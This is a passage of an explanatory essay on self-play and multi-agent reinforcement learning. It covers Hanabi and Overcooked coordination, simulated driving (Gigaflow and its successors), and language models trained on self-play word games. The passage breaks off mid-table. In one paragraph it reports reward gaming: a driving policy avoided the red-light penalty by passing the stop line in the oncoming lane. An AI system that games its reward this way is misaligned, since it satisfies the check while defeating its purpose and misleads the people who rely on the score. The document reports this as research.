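Agents that cooperate with their training partners may still fail with anyone else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios to test for this problem. Researchers train a population of agents on a game, then place some of them in unfamiliar social situations within the same game, including with agents they have never met. The follow-up, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), explains that the tests assume the agents already know the game. The tests therefore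 measure whether social skills carry over to new partners, a narrower kind of transfer than the autocurriculum thesis requires.

The scenarios use bots trained by reinforcement learning, so people don't have to program each one. Melting Pot anticipates adding better bots as learning methods improve. Like AlphaStar's league, such a test would become harder as agents advance, but researchers would have to choose which bots to add.

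Another approach to cooperation is to have an agent account for how its partners learn. A selfish learner usually treats a partner's policy as fixed, so it has no reason to be generous in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it can predict that generosity now will teach the partner to cooperate later, it may benefit from being generous. Vinitsky and colleagues object that some algorithms of this kind need access to the other players' policies. Independent developers may not want to share those policies, whereas anyone can observe a public punishment.

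Researchers have also extended this work to groups that include people. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) cites the research on silly rules and a 2025 article by Köster and colleagues on using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable behaviour among people who share a resource. An agent that helped people in this way would be useful even if it led to no further dilemmas.

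### How long is the chain?

If the no-free-lunch conjecture is right, agents that solve a dilemma by punishing free riders should next have to work out who does the punishing. In most of these experiments, the designers had already solved that problem.

| Experiment | Supplied by the designers | Learned by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | A beam that removes a player for 25 steps | When to use the beam; how to hold a territory |
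| Hughes and colleagues | A fine; envy and guilt | Whom to fine; when to clean the river |
| Köster and colleagues | A fine; the rules; marks on offenders; payment for punishing them | How to catch offenders; which berries to avoid |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A punishing beam; a public record; a motive to punish as the group does | Which behaviour to punish |

None of these experiments shows a long chain of increasingly hard dilemmas. The apple commons comes closest. Its agents responded to the first dilemma by removing one another from the game, which created a second dilemma that they did not solve.

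A longer chain might need longer training, but it would also need actions that these games lack. For example, agents can't hire a watchman if they can't pay him, or avoid a levy that nobody can impose. A better test would let agents transfer goods, make agreements and break them, without any built-in reward for enforcement. Researchers could then see whether a group that solves one dilemma meets another, and whether solving the later ones takes more skill. They would still have to design the basic actions, but the agents would have to use those actions to build any institutions.

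Such a result would support a broader version of the thesis, in which new challenges come from conflicting interests rather than outright competition. It would not show that cooperation without any conflict can also produce such challenges, because players who all receive the same reward have nothing to gain from free riding.

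## Cooperative games, where partners stop surprising each other

When all players receive the same reward, they only have to coordinate. Once they manage that, self-play tends to stop producing anything new.

Suppose two players each pull lever A or lever B, and both score 1 if they pull the same one. If they choose A with probabilities *a* and *b*, their chance of success is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

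At the start both probabilities are ½, and so is the chance of success. If *b* rises to 0.6 by chance, the other player succeeds 60% of the time with A and 40% with B. That player shifts towards A, which gives the partner more reason to choose A too, and soon both always pull it.

In zero-sum self-play, an agent's success rate stays at one half. Cooperative partners succeed together, so their success rate rises to 1 and they have nothing left to learn. Partners who always pull lever A could do just as well with lever B, but a player who tries it alone scores nothing. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Agents in a zero-sum game keep earning rewards for exploiting each other, which gives them varied experience, whereas partners who have found one solution have no incentive to look for another.

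Choosing A is a convention that works only because the partner also follows it. If many pairs train separately, about half will settle on A and half on B. Each pair scores 1, but players from different pairs average only 0.5. With ten levers instead of two, that average would fall to 0.1.

Unfamiliar opponents are less of a problem in competition than unfamiliar partners are in cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a competitive agent plans for the worst and chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points. If its opponent blunders, it gets 7. A cooperative agent counts on its partner to play well and chooses a move that should earn 8, but if the partner blunders, it gets 1, the worst result in the game. But the competitive agent's guarantee holds only if it has reached an equilibrium, and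 KataGo's losses to weak adversaries show that even very strong programs may not have reached one.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 to 5. They score a point per card, so the maximum is 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. A player can give a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or rank in another player's hand. Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so good teams give them extra meaning.

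In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Hanabi through self-play. One method produced a two-player agent that averaged 22.73 points after 20 billion steps. But when the researchers trained 50 agents separately with the same settings, about a third stayed below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving. One possible trap is that players neither give useful hints nor pay attention to the hints they get. A player who starts doing either gains nothing unless their partner changes too.

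The successful agents had developed different codes. One used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used them to indicate which card to play. The ten best agents scored 20 or more with their own copies but far less with one another, and some scored almost nothing with any unfamiliar partner. The scoring exaggerates this drop, since a team that makes three wrong plays gets zero, however many cards it has already played.

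Self-play does not always lead to incompatible codes. Bard and colleagues also trained agents with another method, Rainbow. These agents could remember only the last action, and separate runs arrived at nearly the same strategy. The best of them averaged 20.64, after much less training. Bard and colleagues suspect that the short memory limited how much the strategies could differ.

### Stubborn cooks in Overcooked

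Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it for a shared 20 points. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but much worse with a model that imitated recorded human play. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they always went round in one direction, and kept bumping into human partners until the humans gave way.

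The researchers also trained an agent with a separate model of human play as its partner. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about the same in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around an inflexible partner. The researchers left out games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

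Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to learn about people to cooperate with them. But they acknowledged that their agents might have seen too few situations, and suggested training one agent on many kitchens. Later work tested whether variety could replace human data.

### Varied partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) borrowed a practice used in competitive games, training with past versions of agents. In its method, fictitious co-play, the past versions serve as less skilled partners.

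The researchers trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting weights so that they would settle on different conventions. They kept three frozen copies of each agent: one from the start of training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. A new agent then trained with all 96 copies. Since these partners could not change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

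This agent and a partner model that imitated people delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. When the agent was trained without the less skilled copies, the pair delivered 4.7. In a study with 114 people, the agent and its human partners delivered more soups than people paired with a self-play agent or with an agent trained on a model of human play, and people preferred it to both. An agent could therefore learn to cooperate well with people in these kitchens without human data.

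Adding partners is not enough. Strouse and colleagues also trained 32 agents together, and these did worse with people. A shared reward encourages agents trained together to adopt one way of playing, so the variety disappears. Adding separately trained partners also brought diminishing returns. Average deliveries rose from 8.4 with four partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

Self-play partners may also all learn the same strategy, leaving an agent trained with them unprepared for people who prefer another. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so all the training partners make onion soup. When a person tries to make tomato soup, the agent disrupts the plan. Adding more partners of the same kind would not fix this, because they would also learn to make the soup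 that takes fewer moves.

### Scrambled labels

Another remedy is to prevent arbitrary conventions from forming. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) considers a game with ten levers, nine of which pay 1 if both players choose the same one, while the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine. Agents that had not trained together would match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do much better to choose the tenth lever, the only one they can both recognise as different.

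Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes the labels separately for each player in every training game. In Hanabi, one player's red may be the other's blue, so neither can learn a code that depends on a particular colour. They applied this to an existing self-play method, with and without an extra task in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
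|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved scores with strangers and barely lowered scores with familiar partners. Card prediction alone improved scores with strangers slightly more, perhaps because it encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

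Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so doing well with other programs did not guarantee doing well with people. Scores also may not capture what people want from a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that even the score a person and an agent achieved together in Hanabi only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent.

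Relabelling cannot remove every convention. In Hanabi, agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which two players each choose one of two levers in two rounds. If their choices match in the first round, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule works under any labelling, but a player who repeats won't match one who switches.

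Other-play steers self-play towards a solution that unfamiliar partners are more likely to find. It doesn't keep producing harder tasks either, so learning can still stop once the agents reach that solution.

### Varied kitchens

Jha and colleagues returned to ordinary self-play with a single partner, but changed the kitchen from one game to the next. They first tried the idea on a small grid, where two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. On a fixed grid, one pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the opposite. The agents can't rely on such a rule when the starting positions and green squares change from game to game. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 of the maximum with new partners on a layout they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for ideal play.

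In Overcooked, their generator can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> solvable kitchens. They tested agents in 100 new ones, with partners from separate training runs. Agents trained in one kitchen with fictitious co-play scored zero in all of them. So did agents trained with E3T, which adds randomness to the partner's actions and was the leading method for single kitchens. The agents trained on varied kitchens did far better. They also cooperated better with new partners in the five standard kitchens, where they had not trained. The new kitchens were fairly similar to the standard ones, though, because the generator took its walls from those five and rearranged the equipment.

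Eighty people then played in the two hardest standard kitchens. The agent trained on varied kitchens scored higher with them than fictitious co-play did but lower than E3T, both of which had practised in the test kitchen. People still rated it the better partner. It bumped into them less often and adapted more to what they were doing, though adapting may have lowered the score when their plan was poor.

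This is good evidence that Carroll and colleagues' agents lacked variety. A varied world makes conventions tied to one place less useful, but doesn't eliminate conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) shows that agents trained separately on many kitchens can still behave differently in the same one. It also reports that agents cooperate better when both partners and kitchens vary in training than when only the kitchens do.

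### Partners that expose weaknesses

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains a new partner to expose the learner's weaknesses, has the learner practise with that partner and the earlier ones, then repeats the cycle. The methods described so far don't choose partners or kitchens to make the learner fail.

The generator's reward is based on regret, the measure PAIRED used to choose mazes. Here, regret is the score that the best possible teammate for a given partner would get with that partner, minus the score the learner gets with the same partner.

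| Partner | Score with its best response | Score with the learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a familiar routine | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Goes round the kitchen the other way | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Always blocks the pot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates if its partner first steps left, otherwise blocks the pot for good | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Selecting partners by regret rules out the one that always blocks the pot, just as it ruled out impossible mazes. But it favours the one that sabotages anyone who doesn't know its secret signal, which is something a maze can't do.

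Adding a bonus of λ times the best response's score encourages the generator to produce capable partners. Wang and colleagues prove that the score with the best response will then be at least

(λ*R*<sub>max</sub> + *R*<sub>min</sub>) / (λ + 1),

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest score any team can achieve and *R*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest score any partner can achieve with the learner. If these are 100 and 0, the guarantee is 50 for λ = 1 and 75 for λ = 3. The saboteur still passes because it scores 100 with its best response.

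ROTATE therefore also measures regret from situations that arise during play. Once the saboteur has blocked the pot, even the best possible partner for it could do nothing from that point, so the regret there is zero. Wang and colleagues report that agents trained this way did significantly better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained by earlier methods, in both Overcooked and a food-gathering game.

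An earlier experiment also suggests that hostile partner selection needs such limits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners whose conventions worked badly with one another. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people averaged 3.25 points with an expert human partner. An agent trained with partners produced purely by minimising their scores with one another did not beat that average, but an agent trained with a modified version of the method did.

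### Missing drive or missing variety?

The early agents failed with strangers largely because their training lacked variety. Fictitious co-play and varied kitchens both helped without an adversary, but that variety came from outside the game, through separate training runs and a kitchen generator. Two cooks who already work well together have no reason to invent a new kitchen or a new way of cooking, so in that sense self-play with a shared reward does not drive continued growth on its own.

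ROTATE brings competition back into the choice of partners. The cooks share a reward, but the generator gains when the learner falls short. Wang and colleagues call this open-ended because it keeps generating new partners the learner can learn from. Their own example shows why this may not last. Two players must each grab one of two objects simultaneously, and they succeed only if they choose different ones. Some partners always take the first object and others always take the second. A learner that can't tell them apart will always have regret with at least one kind, even when it has nothing left to learn.

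Choosing partners may not require an adversary either. Kinetix selects scenes that its agent solves about half the time, and a similar rule could select partners with whom the learner succeeds about half the time. That would keep the difficulty suitable without rewarding any agent for the learner's failure, but the rule would still need a supply of new partners.

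## Simulated driving: self-play without a winner

Two cooks who share a reward stop learning once they work well together. Driving, by contrast, is a mixed-motive game, because drivers have separate destinations and each wants the others to give way, but none wants a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Apple in which simulated road users learned to drive among copies of themselves. The agents never saw any human driving, yet they beat the best earlier programs on three driving benchmarks.

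### Streets full of copies

The simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 agents at random positions in a synthetic town. Each agent has its own random destination, often with waypoints. A single policy controls all the agents, but each acts on its own observations, which include the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their destinations or driving preferences.

The reward has nine terms, and at the start of each episode the simulator draws most of their weights at random for each agent. These are some of them:

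| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision at *v* metres per second | −(α + 0.1*v*), with α between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | Between 0 and −3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | Between 0 and −1 |

Other terms reward driving in the middle of the lane in the right direction, or penalise harsh acceleration and reversing. The policy receives the agent's weights on these terms as an input, so one network learns many styles of driving.

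An agent with α = 0 loses one point for a crash at 10 metres per second, and an agent with α = 3 loses four. Suppose forcing its way into a gap would save an agent time worth 0.2 points but carry a 10% chance of a crash at that speed. The expected penalty is 0.1 points for the reckless agent, which should go, and 0.4 for the careful one, which should wait. Other drivers can't see α, so they have to be ready for either kind of agent.

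The agents also vary in length from 0.8 to 7 metres, and in how they accelerate and steer. Up to 5% of them sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Pedestrians are simulated as very small vehicles that follow the same equations of motion. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics and rewards.

The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run.

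### How merging and yielding emerged

Suppose two cars approach a gap wide enough for one. A driver who goes first gains 1 point if the other gives way and loses 9 if they crash, while waiting earns nothing. If the other driver gives way with probability *q*, going is worth

*q* − 9(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 9,

which is positive only if *q* is above 0.9. Among beginners who rarely give way, the best response is to wait. Once the others have learned to give way reliably, it is to go. Neither driver wants the other to fail, yet each one's learning changes what the other should do.

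The distances driven suggest that the agents faced much faster traffic later in training than at the start. In the first 10 billion steps they drove about 3 million km, which at 0.3 seconds per step is an average speed of about 1 metre per second. The average over the whole run was more than 5 metres per second.

At different stages of training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on a road where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one.

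| Steps of experience | What happened at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Cars merged, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Cars in the left lane sometimes got through |
| 100 billion | All cars got through without incident |

The agents needed the full trillion steps to master a harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic into one without traffic lights. They also learned, without being scripted, to take turns when merging, to turn round in several movements when an accident blocked the road, and to circle the block when traffic made a three-point turn difficult. This is good evidence that one agent's progress can change another's task even when no agent is trying to win.

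The other drivers alone did not keep the task at a useful difficulty, though. As the agents improved, most of their experience became uneventful driving in a straight line. The training system therefore discarded the roughly 80% of steps whose results were close to what the value function had predicted. Without this filter, the policy's performance levelled off much lower on one benchmark, and in self-play it failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

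### Results on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. Developers had trained or designed each of the earlier programs for a single benchmark.

| Benchmark (scores out of 100) | Self-play policy | Best earlier program |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

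CARLA is a simulator with hand-designed hazards, such as pedestrians who dart into the road. The other two benchmarks use maps and starting positions from recordings of real traffic. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one from its measures of progress, collisions and leaving the road.

The agents trained only on variants of eight synthetic maps, so they learned more than a set of routes. They transferred much better than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, but every test was of driving, so the results don't show whether the policy learned anything useful for another task.

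In the nuPlan and Waymax tests, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles, setting each one's acceleration from its speed and its distance from whatever was ahead. In Waymax, the vehicles followed the paths that human drivers had taken, but the formula set their speed. The abstract therefore overstates how human the traffic was when it describes the recorded scenarios as taking place "amidst human drivers".

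The nuPlan score also shows little about skill in traffic. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, point out that a program that can't change lanes can score 92.1 on the same benchmark by following its lane and checking for collisions.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in these two benchmarks. On nuPlan, their policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They judged 55.6% unavoidable because of how the other vehicles behaved, and another 41.7% began with the vehicles already touching something. Their policy could have avoided the remaining five. They were judging their own system, but they released videos of the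 failures so others could check.

In a separate test among copies of itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km between crashes reported to the police. The comparison favors the policy because all the other drivers were copies set to drive cautiously, and it may be less safe among drivers unlike itself. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and made each agent perceive its vehicle as slightly larger than it was.

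### Conventions that other drivers don't share

Distelzweig and colleagues tested for this problem with drivers that trained by self-play for 100 billion steps and, unlike Gigaflow's, had fixed rewards. The drivers almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves, but their collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that used the Intelligent Driver Model. More training did not steadily reduce the higher rate. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and keeping to the lane, widened the gap.

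Agents with the same fixed reward can get used to one another, as partners do in Hanabi. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's random preferences an effective remedy, but it takes an enormous amount of training and designers must still choose the range of preferences. If they are right, Gigaflow's robustness depends heavily on variety that its designers supplied.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a clear example of a private convention, in which simulated cars learned to avoid each other without learning the rule that people use. They tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with much smaller networks and less experience, training on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia. They then tested 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked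 where its driver should give way. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenarios. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scenario.

Their policy also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights by sometimes driving past the stop line in the oncoming lane. The penalty applied only to crossing the line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. On one set of CARLA routes, the two versions of their system scored 29 and 30, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Sisask and colleagues trace this gap to specific failures, but the many differences from Gigaflow's training make it hard to tell which choices caused those failures. Their results show that following the same general approach does not guarantee Gigaflow's performance.

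Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe Gigaflow's driving as naturalistic. But on a test of how closely simulated road users reproduce recorded ones, it scored 0.62, only about halfway between vehicles that never moved (0.50) and the recordings themselves (0.72).

### A hand-built reward or a little human data

Gigaflow's agents drive like people in large part because of their reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward "minimalistic", but it directly favours keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights, so competition for road space did not produce these habits on its own. The researchers also limited red lights to ten seconds in training, because an agent that prefers earlier rewards might otherwise gain by driving through a long one.

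Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, criticise the nine terms as laborious to tune. Eugene Vinitsky worked on both projects, so this is partly self-criticism. The agents in the 2026 paper earned 1 point for reaching the destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers say that an agent with a reward this simple may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

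To prevent this, they trained a network to imitate a small sample of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices, much as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. With 30 minutes of human data, the policy caused collisions in 0.7% of scenarios when driving among recorded human traffic, down from 2.1% without the data. It also drove more slowly, averaging 64 steps per episode instead of 38. However, it left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%.

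This result is encouraging for self-play as a training method, because a program trained to imitate 52 days of human driving still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. But the result is also evidence against the idea that interaction alone leads agents to conventions that people share.

### Do the other drivers have to learn?

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the autocurriculum argument to driving, with the surrounding traffic in place of an opponent. But the system, developed at the company Applied Intuition, also adds construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. The paper criticises Gigaflow for relying on randomisation to expose agents to rare situations. Driving agents will not create roadworks however skilled they become, so someone has to add them to the simulator.

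Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents against recorded human traffic, which never learned or reacted. In that kind of traffic, these agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenarios, fewer than the self-play agents. When every car used the same policy, their collision rate rose to 0.8–1.2%, while self-play agents with at least 30 minutes of human data had collisions in 0.2% of scenarios or fewer. Cornelisse and colleagues take this as a sign that training with partners that change makes an agent more robust. But a simpler explanation fits the results at least as well, which is that each agent does best in the kind of traffic it trained in.

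*DriveZero* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly. In one version, only one car learned, among recorded and rule-based traffic. In another, the same policy also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Self-play had no consistent advantage. Its best version averaged 93.1 over six tests, about the same as the version with one learner. The comparison is inexact because the self-play versions had twice as many training updates but ran a quarter as many simulated worlds at once. Still, it suggests that varied traffic may be enough for good driving even if the other drivers never learn.

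### From simulation to real roads

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and left out most of the perception problem. Gigaflow's agents receive a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, which a real car must work out from its sensors. *Pictura* (2026) trains agents on a simplified camera-like view instead, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also applies self-play to images.

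Self-play policies also behave differently from human drivers, which *SPACeR* (2025) identifies as one of the main challenges for real-world use. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their results will carry over to the road. Sisask and colleagues hope to put their policy in a real car in Tartu, but its collision rates are still too high.

PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the company uses self-play to train autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous situations. This is a developer's description of its own training, not a road test that isolates the effect of self-play. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which concerns a different way of training in simulation, reports that real-world use of simulation-trained driving policies remains limited.

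## Language models trained on zero-sum word games

Gigaflow's drivers began with random networks and learned everything in simulation. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Its developers can then improve it through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) credit this reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

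The history of language models challenges the thesis. They have been the most general AI systems since 2019, and neither stage of their training needs an opponent. They learn first from text that people wrote and then from problems, many of which people collected.

Liu and colleagues object that this makes progress depend on experts, who must find problems and decide how to mark the answers in every new subject. This is the "problem problem" again, and they propose self-play to avoid it. They and others have tested this on small models whose weights anyone can download. Such tests can show whether self-play adds to what a model has learned from text, but not how much the leading laboratories use it in training their own models.

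### Three simple games

SPIRAL trains a language model on three games for two players, all written out as text:

- **Tic-Tac-Toe**, or noughts and crosses.
- **Kuhn Poker**, which has only three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one and can bet that it is the higher.
- **Simple Negotiation**, in which the players trade wheat, wood and other resources that each of them values differently. A trade can benefit both, but the reward depends only on who wins.

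The same model plays both sides. On each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move. At the end, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winner wrote, including the reasoning, more probable.

Rewards need adjusting because the two sides of a game are rarely equal. The first player in Tic-Tac-Toe has an advantage, so winning from that side shows less skill. SPIRAL keeps a running average *b* of the rewards for each side of each game. After a game with reward *R*, the average becomes 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*, and the model learns from the difference *R* − *b*. If the average is 0.3 for the first player and −0.3 for the second, a win (*R* = 1) counts as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35%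 to 12%.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, for 400 steps. This took about 25 hours on eight graphics processors. They then gave the model six mathematics tests and two tests of wider knowledge and reasoning, none of which involves games.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score on eight tests |
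|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn Poker against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Kuhn Poker against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Copying 25,000 games won by a larger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play on Simple Negotiation | 40.0 |
| Self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.3 |
| Self-play on Kuhn Poker | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| Mathematics problems, then self-play on all three games | 48.1 |

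The 10.5-point gain on tests unrelated to the games is far better transfer than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents achieved. The gain is unlikely to be luck, since the average varied by only about half a point across three runs. Self-play also did better than copying, and doubling the number of copied games did not help.

Liu and colleagues think the games help with mathematics because they teach habits of reasoning. In the three-card game, for example, a player with the jack who faces a bet can consider two cases. Folding loses one chip, while calling loses two, because the jack can't win. When the model had to find whole numbers that satisfy *m*<sup>2</sup> + 2·3<sup>*n*</sup> = *m*(2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1), it also worked through cases, trying *n* = 0, then 1, then 2 and so on.

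Another language model examined poker games and mathematics solutions that the trained model produced late in training. It found reasoning by cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are consistent with useful habits carrying over from poker to mathematics. But the trained model may not have learned those habits from the games, since it had probably read many solutions by cases during pretraining.

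The gains began to level off after extended training. Liu and colleagues expect diminishing returns from longer training and leave open how well the method would work in more complex settings. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of transfer but no evidence of open-ended growth.

### Does the opponent have to improve?

The model's average rose by 9.4 points when it trained on Kuhn Poker through self-play, but it gained nothing overall from playing the same game against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite or Mistral-Small-3, neither of which changed during training. This suggests that the benefit did not come simply from practising poker.

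Liu and colleagues attribute this to how hard the opponent was to beat. In self-play, the model won 51–52% of games against a copy from 16 steps earlier, so its opponent improved as it did. It won no games against Gemini early on, then 37.5% after 128 steps and 62.5% after 384. They take the last figure as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini instead of continuing to learn.

Losing every game probably did hold the model back at the start, but difficulty is a poor explanation for what happened later. A 62.5% win rate gives a *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.234, which is 94% of the maximum, so Gemini was still a suitable opponent by that measure. A better explanation is that Gemini played in a limited number of ways, so the model could learn to beat it without learning anything more general.

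Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found more evidence for this in *MARSHAL*. They started with Qwen3-4B, which could already reason step by step, and trained one version on Tic-Tac-Toe by self-play and another against a fixed expert. When moving first, the version trained against the expert scored 88.0 at Tic-Tac-Toe, compared with 75.3 for the self-play version. At Connect Four, which neither had practised, it scored only 20.4, compared with 30.7. A version trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored zero at all five other games. This may mean that it could no longer produce usable moves, not just that it lacked the right strategies.

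So self-play clearly produces more widely useful skills than training against one fixed opponent. But a copy that learns becomes both stronger and different, and neither project tested the two changes separately. They could have done so with a large, varied set of opponents that never learn, or with a series of increasingly strong opponents chosen in advance. In simulated driving, varied traffic that never learned was about as useful as traffic that did.

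*MARSHAL* also includes a cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on seven sets of mathematics and science questions. The models answered alone, in a debate where one side had to argue against the other's answer, and in a team that worked on the answer together. The table shows how many points each kind of training added to the average score.

| Self-play on | Alone | Debate | Team |
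|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | +2.8 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Kuhn Poker | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Small Hanabi | +1.3 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| All three | +2.1 | +3.5 | +3.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The debate results fit this, but poker, a competitive game, improved team performance exactly as much as Hanabi, a cooperative one. The differences are also too small to be strong evidence. The largest team gain on a single test was 10 points on a set of 30 competition problems, or three more correct answers.

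Averaged over the three settings, Hanabi and poker each added about 1.7 points. A model can therefore get this kind of benefit from a game without an opponent, which counts against the claim that competition is necessary. Cooperative self-play might still run out of new challenges sooner than competitive self-play if training continued much longer.

### Copying games and playing them

People supplied SPIRAL's three games, so the method still depended on people for its tasks, though these were now games instead of exam questions. GameSmith, a system by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to write new games. The model fills in the rules of a template based on one of SPIRAL's games, while fixed code assigns the rewards and prevents players from seeing hidden cards. A second language model then programs the same game from the written description. If the two programs give different results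 for the same moves, the system rejects the game. GameSmith produced 26 new games, bringing the total to 29 families with SPIRAL's three. It also produced many variants with different rules, board sizes or symbols.

Some valid games give players nothing to learn. In one of the negotiation games, every trade left at least one side worse off, so a program that tried to maximise its score never traded, and all its games ended in draws. Li and colleagues had to add a further test to exclude such games.

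In the first stage of training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to copy its reasoning and moves. In the second stage, the smaller model improves by self-play. Average scores on 13 reasoning tests show how much each stage adds. As a control, some models instead copied Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics, logic and other problems, using the same amount of training text.

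| Model | Before | Copied non-game reasoning | Copied games | Copied games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
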